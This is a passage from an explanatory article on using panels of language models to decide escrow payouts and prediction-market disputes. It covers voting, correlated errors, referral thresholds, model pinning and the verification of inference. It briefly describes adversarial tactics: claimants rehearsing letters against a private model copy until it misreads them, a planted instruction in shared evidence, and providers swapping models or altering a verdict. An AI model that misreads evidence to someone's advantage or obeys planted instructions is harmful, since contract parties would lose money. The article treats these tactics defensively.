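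It is better to publish everything and leave the claimant little to vary. Rehearsal is powerful when the claimant can try hundreds of letters with different emphasis and wording. If the judging step receives only the reason for the closure, as given by three named sources with five possible entries each, there are 125 combinations. The parties can run them all and read every verdict before signing, so a supplier who rehearses afterwards will find nothing that the buyer has not already seen. The parties could even store the 125 verdicts in a table for code to look up, so the model would only fill in the forms.

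A supplier with a copy of the extracting model can still revise a letter until the model enters the wrong hours on the form. The parties should therefore fill in the three decisive forms only from records that arrive directly from the port, the terminal operator and the weather service. A letter from the supplier can prompt a person to look at the case again, but it should never be enough to release the $50,000.

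## Combining models and referring hard cases to people

Even with records directly from the port, a model may misjudge whether the storm caused the closure. The escrow program could ask three models and follow the majority. It could also refer the case to a person when the models disagree.

### Why a vote needs separate mistakes

Suppose each of three models is right 82% of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

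0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.914

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 91% of the time, which removes about half of a single model's errors. This is a case of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If all three models err on the same cases, the majority is right 82% of the time, and the extra models add expense without improving accuracy.

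Researchers measure this overlap as the correlation between the models' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ among k models into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With three models and a correlation of 0.6, the result is about 1.4. The formula measures how much separate information the votes contain but does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

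### Three models on 1,189 market questions

Kota compared several ways of combining models on the settled Kalshi questions, giving every model the same evidence file.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate followed by a vote | 76.11% |

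The paper's text identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano, but its tables call it GPT-4o, so it is unclear which one ran.

The majority vote answered about six more questions correctly than DeepSeek did alone, and the weighted vote about 12 more. Kota calls the weighted vote's gain significant but shows no test of it against the best single model. That gain is far below the nine points that independent models would have produced. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

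Voting helped most on politics, where the weighted vote scored 79.4% and the best single model scored 76.2%. On elections, the weighted vote scored lower than the best single model (91.3% compared with 95.0%) because two mistaken models sometimes outvoted one that was right.

### Five kinds of failure

Kota sorts the wrong answers into five types. Four of them can occur whether or not the models see one another's answers.

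| Failure | Example from the market questions | How it could happen in the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Ten articles listed hosts of *Saturday Night Live*, but none mentioned Glen Powell, who had hosted | The file lacks the terminal operator's records |
| Temporal reasoning error | Every source on a stock index was an old forecast, and the models concluded that the index never reached the level in question | The models treat a missing log as proof that the port was open |
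| Hallucination | The question was whether the word "Star" appears in an album's lyrics, but one model took it to mean a performer called Star | A model invents a requirement for a signed order |
| Shared bias | The sources implied cuts to Medicaid, a US health programme, above the required $800 billion, but the models answered NO because no source confirmed that the bill had become law | The models reject a valid claim unless a notice states the cause outright |

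In all four examples, the three models gave the same wrong answer, so voting could not have corrected it. A planted instruction in a shared file can also mislead every model. Better evidence would have fixed the first two cases, as would a "not enough evidence" verdict, which Kota recommends adding. The same may be true of the Medicaid case, because the lack of any proof of a law is a good reason for a model not to answer YES.

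The fifth type, persuasive error propagation, occurs only in debate, when a model that is confident and wrong persuades one that was right.

### Newer models still fail together

The models in that experiment are no longer among the strongest, but stronger models' mistakes are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement on wrong answers was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

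Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right in 91 to 93% of pairs, and the majority vote was right in 93.3%. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were again worth about 1.4 independent votes.

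Adding weaker models made the votes more independent but did not always make the majority more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best. Builders therefore need to test a proposed panel on the actual task.

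Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the best single model matched or beat the panel on every task. On the main task, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models' errors were independent. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

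A person may add more independent information than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### Why debate does not repair the vote

In a debate, each model reads the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again. Kota cites an earlier experiment in which debate raised arithmetic accuracy from about 70% to 95%. A model can check each step of a calculation, but it has no comparable way to check an argument about why a port closed.

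Kota attributes debate's low score on the market questions to models persuading each other of wrong answers, but this cannot explain a fall of about seven points. Across all three models, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two answers out of 3,567. Some mistakes did spread, as the OpenAI model abandoned 26 right answers and corrected only 16 wrong ones.

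Even in the first round of the debate, before the models saw one another's answers, the answers all three agreed on were right only 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous answers in the voting experiment. The two experiments used different instructions, which may account for much of the gap. The result is a reason not to use this particular debate system, but it is weak evidence that persuasion lowered accuracy.

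In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by having three copies of a model debate and three copies reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. They repeated this with three small open models. Debate improved on the initial vote by at most about one percentage point, and it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than reconsidering alone did. After 12 rounds, three debating copies were worth barely more than one independent vote, while three copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.7 to 2.1.

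Batra and colleagues also interrupted models right after they read the other answers. Among the models that later changed their answer, about half to two-thirds already favoured the new one before writing any reasoning. A model's written explanation for changing its answer may therefore come after the change and reveal little about its cause.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found no advantage for debate in a test of 4,900 questions. Majority accuracy rose from 76.22% to 77.35% whether the models debated or reconsidered alone, and debate used 57% more tokens. The escrow program should have its models judge each case separately, because debate would cost more and make their agreement weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

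### Acting only when the models agree

A builder can use the vote for selective automation, in which the program acts only on verdicts that look reliable and refers the rest to people. Kota grouped the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
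| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

When the models disagreed, the majority answer was little better than a coin toss, however confident the models were. Their confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only when they agreed. A program that acted only on unanimous, high-confidence answers would decide 563 of the questions (47%) without a person and get 12 of them wrong.

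The true error rate could be higher than 2.1%. Twelve errors in 563 independent questions would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3.4%, and these questions were not all independent, because the full set of 1,189 came from only 703 markets. Kota also chose the dividing line and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so the result might be worse on new ones.

### When to pay, refuse or refer

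Whether an error rate of 2.1% is acceptable depends on the losses the errors cause. In the escrow, let p be the probability that the condition is met, and suppose that p is calibrated, so that, for example, the condition is met in 90% of the cases where p is 0.9.

Paying has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $50,000, and refusing has one of p × $10,000. Without human review, the program should pay when the first amount is smaller:

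(1 − p) × 50,000 < 10,000 × p, so p > 50,000 / 60,000 ≈ 0.833

Now suppose a person can review the file for $200 and always reaches the right verdict. Automatic payment is cheaper than review only if (1 − p) × $50,000 is below $200, which requires p above 0.996. Automatic refusal is cheaper only if p × $10,000 is below $200, which requires p below 0.02. The program should refer all cases in between to the person.

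| p | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $49,500 | $100 | $200 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $200 | Refer |
| 0.90 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $200 | Refer |
| 0.99 | $500 | $9,900 | $200 | Refer |
| 0.998 | $100 | $9,980 | $200 | Pay |

By this standard, even the most reliable group of answers in Kota's study would need review. If 2.1% of "met" verdicts were wrong, automatic payment would lose an average of about $1,070 per case. At the same error rate, the expected loss from a "not met" verdict would be about $213, slightly more than the $200 cost of a review. For a $20 bet, the expected loss would be about 43 cents, so a review would not be worthwhile.

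### When p is overconfident

These thresholds fail if p is not calibrated. Suppose the interpreter gives a group of claims a p of 0.999, but only 98% of them are valid. The program pays them all automatically. The expected loss is $50 per claim, but the actual average is $1,000, five times the cost of a review. The same can happen with refusals. If 6% of the claims given a p of 0.01 are valid, each refusal loses $600 on average instead of the expected $100.

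Overconfidence does much less harm between the thresholds. For example, a claim with a stated probability of 0.90 and a true probability of 0.75 goes to a person whichever figure is used.

A builder can correct p, the interpreter's stated probability that the condition is met, by grouping past files with similar values of p and replacing those values with the share of files in the group where the condition was met. This takes many files. If the interpreter gave 50 files a p of 0.999 and the condition was met in all 50, the true share could still be as low as about 94%.

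Automatic refusals are therefore easier to justify than automatic payments. About 150 "not met" verdicts without an error would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the interpreter's refusals are wrong. Automatic payments require about 750 error-free "met" verdicts, and until the parties have that many, a person should check every proposed payment. A supplier may also be able to appeal if the program refuses a valid claim.

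### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Some methods set the threshold for automatic action with a mathematical guarantee. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the builder first collects human-labelled cases, usually about 500. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and uses these cases to calculate an upper bound on how often the accepted verdicts would disagree with the human majority. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the builder's target.

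Jung and colleagues prompt the model several times to get a better measure of its confidence. Each prompt includes examples of how a different person labelled similar cases, and they average the results. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first is not confident enough. In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 56% of cases automatically. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, as the theory predicted. A system that relied on GPT-4's own confidence met it in only 42%.

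The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source, in the same mix, as the labelled ones. It also allows a 10% chance that the chosen threshold misses the target. It covers agreement with the people who supplied the labels, who may be wrong. In the escrow, even if the parties had 500 labelled "met" verdicts and every one was right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.46%. That is above the 0.4% that automatic payment requires, so the method would refer every proposed payment to a person.

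Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, also uses labelled cases to set a threshold. Its standard form returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from control of the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose an interpreter returns both "met" and "not met" for 80 of 100 files and a single verdict for the other 20, and five of those single verdicts are wrong. The set contains the right answer for 95% of the files, but a quarter of the verdicts the program could act on are wrong.

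The method in Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, controls the error rate among accepted verdicts directly. It chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies a simple condition on the labelled cases:

accepted cases ≥ (errors among them + 1) / target error rate

For the escrow's 0.4% target, this means 250 accepted "met" verdicts with no error, or 500 with one. This method needs fewer cases than that of Jung and colleagues because its guarantee is weaker. The error rate stays below the target on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but a particular builder's threshold may give an error rate above the target.

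*SCOPE* also requires the labelled and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new port operator could break this assumption, as could a claimant who submits only files that have already fooled a private copy of the interpreter.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a quick test of whether a target is realistic. If a model's overall error rate is above the target, the smallest share of cases that any method must refer is:

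(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

The majority vote on the market questions had an error rate of 17.07%, so meeting a target of 0.4% would require referring at least 16.7% of cases to people, and that minimum would be enough only if the models had been wrong on every case referred. The rule based on agreement and confidence referred 53% of cases and still left an error rate of 2.1%.

Kotte also set thresholds on one data set and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such tests, the error rate among the accepted answers was still above the target. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the system judged responses from chatbots that had not appeared among the labelled cases, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. A threshold set on storms at one port might therefore still work if the style of notices changed,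 but fail at a port with different cranes and records.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

The escrow thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right, but referred cases tend to be hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for each case. On average, 90% of people chose the majority label on the cases their system decided, compared with 82% on the cases it declined.

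Suppose the reviewer reaches the wrong verdict on 1% of files, whether or not the claim is valid. The expected cost of a review is then $200 plus 1% of the loss from a wrong decision. The program should lower its threshold for automatic payment slightly, from 0.996 to 0.994. But it should raise its threshold for automatic refusal from 0.02 to 0.067, because a person reviewing a weak claim might wrongly pay $50,000.

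The program can also make the reviewer less accurate by showing the models' reasoning. Kota cites a study in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not. The escrow's reviewer should read the port's records and write down a verdict before seeing the models' answers.

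## Fixing the model and proving which one ran

The escrow parties' test results apply only to the model and prompt they tested. If either changes between signing and the storm, a combination they did not test will determine who gets the $50,000.

In his article for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall proposes a way to prevent this. Before trading starts, whoever creates a market publishes the model, prompt and sources on a blockchain, specifying a dated version of the model, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. When the market ends, that model runs with that prompt, and its output decides who gets paid. Under this scheme, Polymarket could not have added its note about confirmation to the Strategy market after the sale became public.

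Besides the publisher's investments in the sector, Hall personally advises blockchain protocols and technology companies.

### Pricing a flawed judge

Hall's strongest argument is that traders can price a flawed judge as long as it is predictable. This works for a bias that the parties have measured. Suppose the port has a 20% chance of closing in a way that meets the condition. With a perfect judge, the supplier's right to $50,000 is worth $10,000. If tests show that the model refuses 10% of valid claims, the right is worth $9,000, and the supplier can ask for another $1,000 elsewhere in the deal.

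Testing the pinned model beforehand can also work for some disputes over wording. Hall describes a market of more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and international observers alleged fraud. It was unclear whether official information or credible reporting should settle the bets. A trader could have made up an example of a disputed election, given it to the pinned model before betting, and seen which kind of source it followed.

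The parties can't do this for a case that nobody has imagined. Suppose a storm leaves the berths ready for ships, but the pilots who guide ships into the harbour refuse to go out. The parties' definition of "closed" depends on whether any suitable berth "accepted ships", which a model could read either way. Pinning the model may keep its reading the same, but the parties can't price a reading they don't know about. A trader with small bets in a thousand markets can treat such surprises as an average cost, but the supplier has one contract and either receives $50,000 or doesn't. This is another reason why Hall's advice to begin with low-stakes contracts is sensible.

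### What the parties have to pin

To commit a file to a blockchain, a program computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and publishes it. Changing a single comma in the file gives a different hash, so anyone with a copy can check that it matches the original by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one. The hash doesn't contain the file, so both parties have to keep copies.

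| Part | What to record | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | A hash of the file, or the full dated name of a hosted model | A general name such as "latest" starts to refer to a new model |
| Prompt | The full text, with the definitions and decided cases | One side adds a helpful sentence |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, maximum length of output | The model reasons for less time, or stops before its verdict |
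| Serving software | Version, number format, type of chip | Different rounding changes a close verdict |
| Search tools | The service, the query and the number of results | The same query returns different pages |
| Source list | Each source, and which version of a document counts | A provisional log replaces the final one |

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests through an API. They never see the weights, so they can hash only the model's name and must trust the provider to keep the same weights behind that name. This is especially risky with general names such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which Google moved to a different model in January 2026 and again in May.

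A provider may remove a setting that a contract specifies. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the temperature setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, and requests that include it return an error. A builder who wrote "temperature 0" into a contract would need other instructions for that version. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, which is a good reason for the parties to keep the prompt in their own files.

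Search is the hardest part to hold constant, because the web and the search company's index both change. Saved copies let a reviewer see what the model read, but nobody can know in advance what the search will find. The escrow avoids most of this problem by taking its decisive records from three named sources.

### When the provider withdraws the model

A long contract can outlast its model. As of early December 2026, the three largest American providers had quite different policies.

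| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | They fail with an error | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November |
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models, less for safety or legal reasons | The standard API refuses them | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
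| Google | Advance notice, with no stated minimum | For some models, a successor answers them | Gemini 4 Argon: notice on 1 December 2026, successor takes over on 15 December |

OpenAI's list also gives GPT-4o only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The OpenAI model in Kota's panel was either GPT-4o or GPT-5 Nano, and GPT-5 Nano shuts down on 11 December. By mid-January, outsiders will therefore be unable to repeat that experiment through the standard API. Published dates are also provisional. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives the earliest dates on which models might retire, and Anthropic promises that Claude Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027.

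Anthropic could retire a model between the signing and the storm. If the parties sign in December and Anthropic gives notice on 1 January, the model could be unavailable by 2 March, the day before their window opens.

Automatically sending requests to a model's successor is more dangerous than returning an error, because an error stops the program and somebody notices. With automatic routing, the program receives a normal-looking verdict from a model that nobody tested. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, two months after Argon's general release. In the Artificial Analysis test, Carbon guessed more often than Argon when it lacked the answer, so a builder who chose Argon because it guessed less would lose some of that advantage without changing any code.

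The parties can avoid retirement by choosing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw the copy the parties already have. However, the best open models trail the best hosted ones, and by the end of a ten-year contract the model would be ten years old and everyone would have had time to study its weaknesses.

A contract that relies on a hosted model therefore needs a fallback clause, which should cover several points:

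- **When it applies:** the model returns an error, the provider announces that another model will answer, or a pinned setting disappears. The program should stop if the provider reports a different model name from the pinned one.
- **Which model comes next:** the parties name one or two successors at signing, so that neither can choose after seeing the storm.
- **What the successor has to pass:** it must give the agreed verdicts on the decided cases and on test files that the parties have saved. Both sides see the results before it judges a real claim.
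- **What happens if none passes:** a person decides, for $200.

A successor model can match the original on every saved file and still give a different answer about the pilots' refusal, so passing the test does not show that the two are equivalent. The test should still catch a model that doesn't apply the definitions. For a single $50,000 payment, the parties could go straight to the person instead.

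### Why a pinned model can still vary

Even with the weights, prompt and settings fixed, a model at temperature 0 may answer the same file differently, because rounding depends on the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰ and disappears.

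Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size. The server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Engineers often blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same results.

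Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight. With new kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

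Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the first difference was harmless. In the escrow, an early difference between "the notice says the berths closed" and "the notice says the berths would close" could change the model's verdict.

Later work found gaps in this solution. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. The tests varied the batch, the way the server divided a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation, then checked whether the scores for the next token matched to the last bit. Three of the four configurations matched every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. A tiny mismatch in scores rarely changes a word, so these results don't mean that verdicts would often change.

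Qin and colleagues then built their own server, Vosti, and formally verified that such changes cannot affect its output, given some assumptions about the compiler and chip. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee covers one fixed installation on a single graphics processor (GPU). It doesn't extend to a different chip, compiler version or number format, so two parties with different machines could still get different scores.

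Hosted services seldom promise repeatable answers, probably because doing so would slow them down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one customer's request for a reproducible answer could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. It instead checks and repeats only the requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, which lets the server keep most of its fast kernels. The escrow has few files and doesn't need fast answers, so a builder with a private server could run each file alone.

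### Checking which model ran

Whoever runs the model could secretly use a different one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money, such as substituting a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer digits or reducing reasoning time. In the escrow, a party that ran the model itself could also invent the output.

**Re-execution** means somebody else runs the same model on the same file and compares the results. The checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method where both runs also share a seed, the number that determines the random choices. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the promised model from a copy compressed to 4-bit weights.

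Other checks compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and allow for small rounding differences. But a dishonest provider can write any text, feed it through the real model, and compute matching fingerprints afterwards, so a match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.

Customers of closed models have no reference weights, so they can only compare the service with its own past outputs, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). The escrow parties could send the same test files every week and look for changes. This might reveal that the model had changed, but it cannot identify which model is running.

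**Secure hardware** isolates the computation inside a chip, which signs a statement about the software it loaded. The customer doesn't need the weights. Song objects that this method moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose keys and built-in software have to be sound, and works only on certain chips.

**Cryptographic proofs** let a provider prove that an output came from a particular model. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. The provider has to publish a commitment to the weights first. Otherwise, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains, the proof establishes only that some private weights would produce the output.

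Such proofs are quick to check but slow to make. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Since a model makes roughly one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments.

Proving has become much faster since then. *Sable* (2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation in about 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At zkLLM's rate, the same work would take about 16 minutes. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is even faster, committing to a whole run in about 6 milliseconds, but its security depends on experimental evidence about how models behave as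 well as on cryptography.

According to Song, most full proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the provider serves customers a version that uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when the model's top options are nearly tied, and an honest provider then cannot prove the answer it gave. *FlashProve-Next* lets the provider serve the model normally and prove a random sample of the steps afterwards. For a very small model (0.6 billion parameters), making a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU.

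By default, however, Song's method tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. It can still catch a provider that runs a cheaper model throughout, but a provider could cheat the escrow by changing one word. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then "not met", deleting "not" reverses the verdict but changes only about 0.1% of the output. Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the guarantee. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still not guarantee detection.

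Re-execution is the best choice for two parties and one payment. The buyer and supplier can each run the same open model on the same signed file for very little money, and the program acts only if both report the same verdict. A party that dislikes the verdict could lie about its result, but this would only send the case to a person, at a cost of $200. A near-tie that came out differently on the two machines would also go to a person, who should decide such cases.

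### Gensyn's case for a neutral oracle

Traders in a public market may not be able to run the model themselves, but Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* argues that fixing the weights and prompt before betting starts also makes the first answer independent of who has bet on what. Gensyn is developing such an oracle, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

At UMA, the person who proposes an answer can see the bets, and half of the votes are enough to overturn it. Gensyn would require a larger share, α, to overturn a model's answer. An attacker then needs a share of α to overturn a correct answer, but only 1 − α to protect a wrong one. If the model's error rate is ε, Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of two products:

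vulnerability = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

With an error rate of 5% and a threshold of 50%, the vulnerability is 0.475. Raising the threshold to 95% reduces it to 0.0475. If attackers can influence the first answer, no threshold brings the worst case below 0.5.

The mathematics is correct, but it depends heavily on ε. If an attacker tests files privately and finds one that the model always misreads, ε for that file is 1 and the vulnerability is 0.95. Gensyn acknowledges that models' errors follow patterns that attackers can learn, and suggests auditing models on settled questions and paying people to find biases. A 95% threshold also lets anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes stop a wrong answer from being overturned. Gensyn cites a Wall Street Journal finding that nine accounts hold nearly half of UMA's voting power in Polymarket disputes, or about 5% each on average.

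Although the model is independent of the bets, bettors can still try to change the evidence it reads. The traders who threatened Emanuel Fabian were trying to change his report, and a pinned model would have read whatever he published. Gensyn leaves corrupted sources to later work.

### A verified run of a wrong reading

Gensyn also sets aside disputes over wording, which it thinks people should solve by writing more precise contracts. Proof of execution can't settle these disputes, because it shows only that a certain model produced a certain output from a certain prompt and file. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would be reproducible. As with a solver's proof about the port formula, the result depends on the input someone supplied.

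Suppose the parties had pinned the original sentence without their definitions, and the model had classified a port that turned away 70% of its ships as "substantially closed". The hash of the prompt would match, both parties' runs would return "met", and a cryptographic proof would confirm every multiplication. The program would pay the supplier $50,000, even though one suitable berth had stayed open and the buyer had never agreed that this counted as a closure. The buyer could no longer argue that somebody had swapped the model, only that its answer misapplied the contract, and would need someone with the power to hear that argument before the program paid.

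## Delaying execution and hearing challenges

The escrow program can give the buyer that chance by treating the interpreter's verdict as a proposal. It announces "met", waits for a fixed challenge period, and pays only if nobody entitled to object has done so. A referral happens only when the program flags its own verdict as uncertain, but a challenge can also catch a mistake that every model was confident about, as long as somebody notices it in time.

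### Limiting the damage from one verdict

A challenge period is one of several ways to make a wrong verdict less expensive, and each works on a different kind of error.

| Measure | Example | Errors it limits or catches |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | An insurer stops automatic payments at $500,000 a day | A fault that repeats across many claims |
| Staged payment | The supplier gets $10,000 now and $40,000 in two weeks | Errors that come to light soon after the verdict |
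| Delay | Nobody gets paid for ten days | Late documents, such as the missing port log |
| Notice with reasons | Both sides receive the verdict and the sentences it relied on | Misread evidence that the losing side can recognise |
| Appeal | A person rereads the file and can change the verdict | Misread evidence and misapplied definitions |
| Reversal | The supplier has to return the money | Errors found after payment, if the money is still within reach |

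A cap limits the losses of an insurer facing the 500 rehearsed claims described earlier, which would cost $25 million without one. With the cap, the system pays ten claims on the first day, and then a person reviews them. The cap does not protect an individual buyer, because the first wrong payment still goes out.

Staging the payment lowers the accuracy needed to pay automatically. With only $10,000 at risk, paying without a review costs less than reviewing if fewer than 2% of "met" verdicts are wrong, compared with 0.4% for the full $50,000. But if a person then reviews the other $40,000, the parties save nothing on reviews, and the only benefit is that the supplier gets some of the money sooner.

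Holding the escrow's $50,000 for ten days costs the supplier about $137 at 10% annual interest. Delay can cost much more when many people are waiting. By March 2026, traders had bet more than $115 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that repeated challenges held up the payouts.

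A delay also achieves nothing if nobody knows there is a decision to challenge. In July 2025 the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18–1 at baseball, but Polymarket's market on the game settled for the Dodgers on 5 July. Polymarket Guide's *Astros vs. Dodgers* puts the losses at over $217,000. Anyone could have objected during the challenge period, but Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* says the site showed the proposed answer only in a part of the page that users often overlook. The escrow program should therefore send its notice directly to both parties and require them to acknowledge it.

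Polymarket refunded the people who lost money on that game. A smart contract usually can't take a payment back, so someone outside it with money or legal power has to reverse the payment. That power can also be misused. After a trader's error on baseball bets, Kalshi changed the prices of completed trades, and InGame found that some of the new prices were more than 20 cents on the dollar away from what one would expect. Kalshi's rules allow no appeal against such adjustments.

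### How a challenge works at UMA

UMA is the best-documented system of this kind. Polymarket's *Resolution* and UMA's own documentation describe these steps:

1. Polymarket sends UMA a question with its rules, a reward, a bond and a minimum challenge period.
2. Someone proposes an answer and posts the bond, typically $750.
3. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer is final, and the proposer gets the bond back with the reward.
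4. After a first dispute, the software opens a new round with a new proposal.
5. After a second dispute, the question goes to people who have staked UMA's token, meaning that they have locked it up as security. They debate for one or two days, vote secretly for 24 hours, then reveal their votes over the next 24.
6. An answer wins when it has 65% of all staked tokens. The winner of the dispute recovers the bond and receives half of the loser's.

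An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, while one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Older Polymarket documentation explains that the software ignores the first dispute so that a mistaken or malicious one doesn't delay the market.

Polymarket is now replacing the software around this process. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the new version can settle markets through UMA, Chainlink or other sources. According to an audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin, the bond and challenge period can vary within a range registered for each question. A market worth $100 million could then have a longer challenge period than one worth $1,000, which seems sensible.

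### Why the published dispute rates differ

UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives a dispute rate of about 1.3%, and UMA's *What Is a Prediction Market Dispute* gives 1.67% for an earlier period. A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a vote. That figure is compatible with UMA's because it counts votes rather than disputes.

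| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1.67% | Disputed proposals | All proposals |
| About 0.4% | Markets that had a dispute (558) | All markets up to October 2025, including open ones (140,582) |
| 0.2% | Contracts that went to a vote | All contracts |

Wen and colleagues collected the data for the middle row. If a market's first proposal is disputed and its second is accepted, the market counts in the top two rows but not the bottom one.

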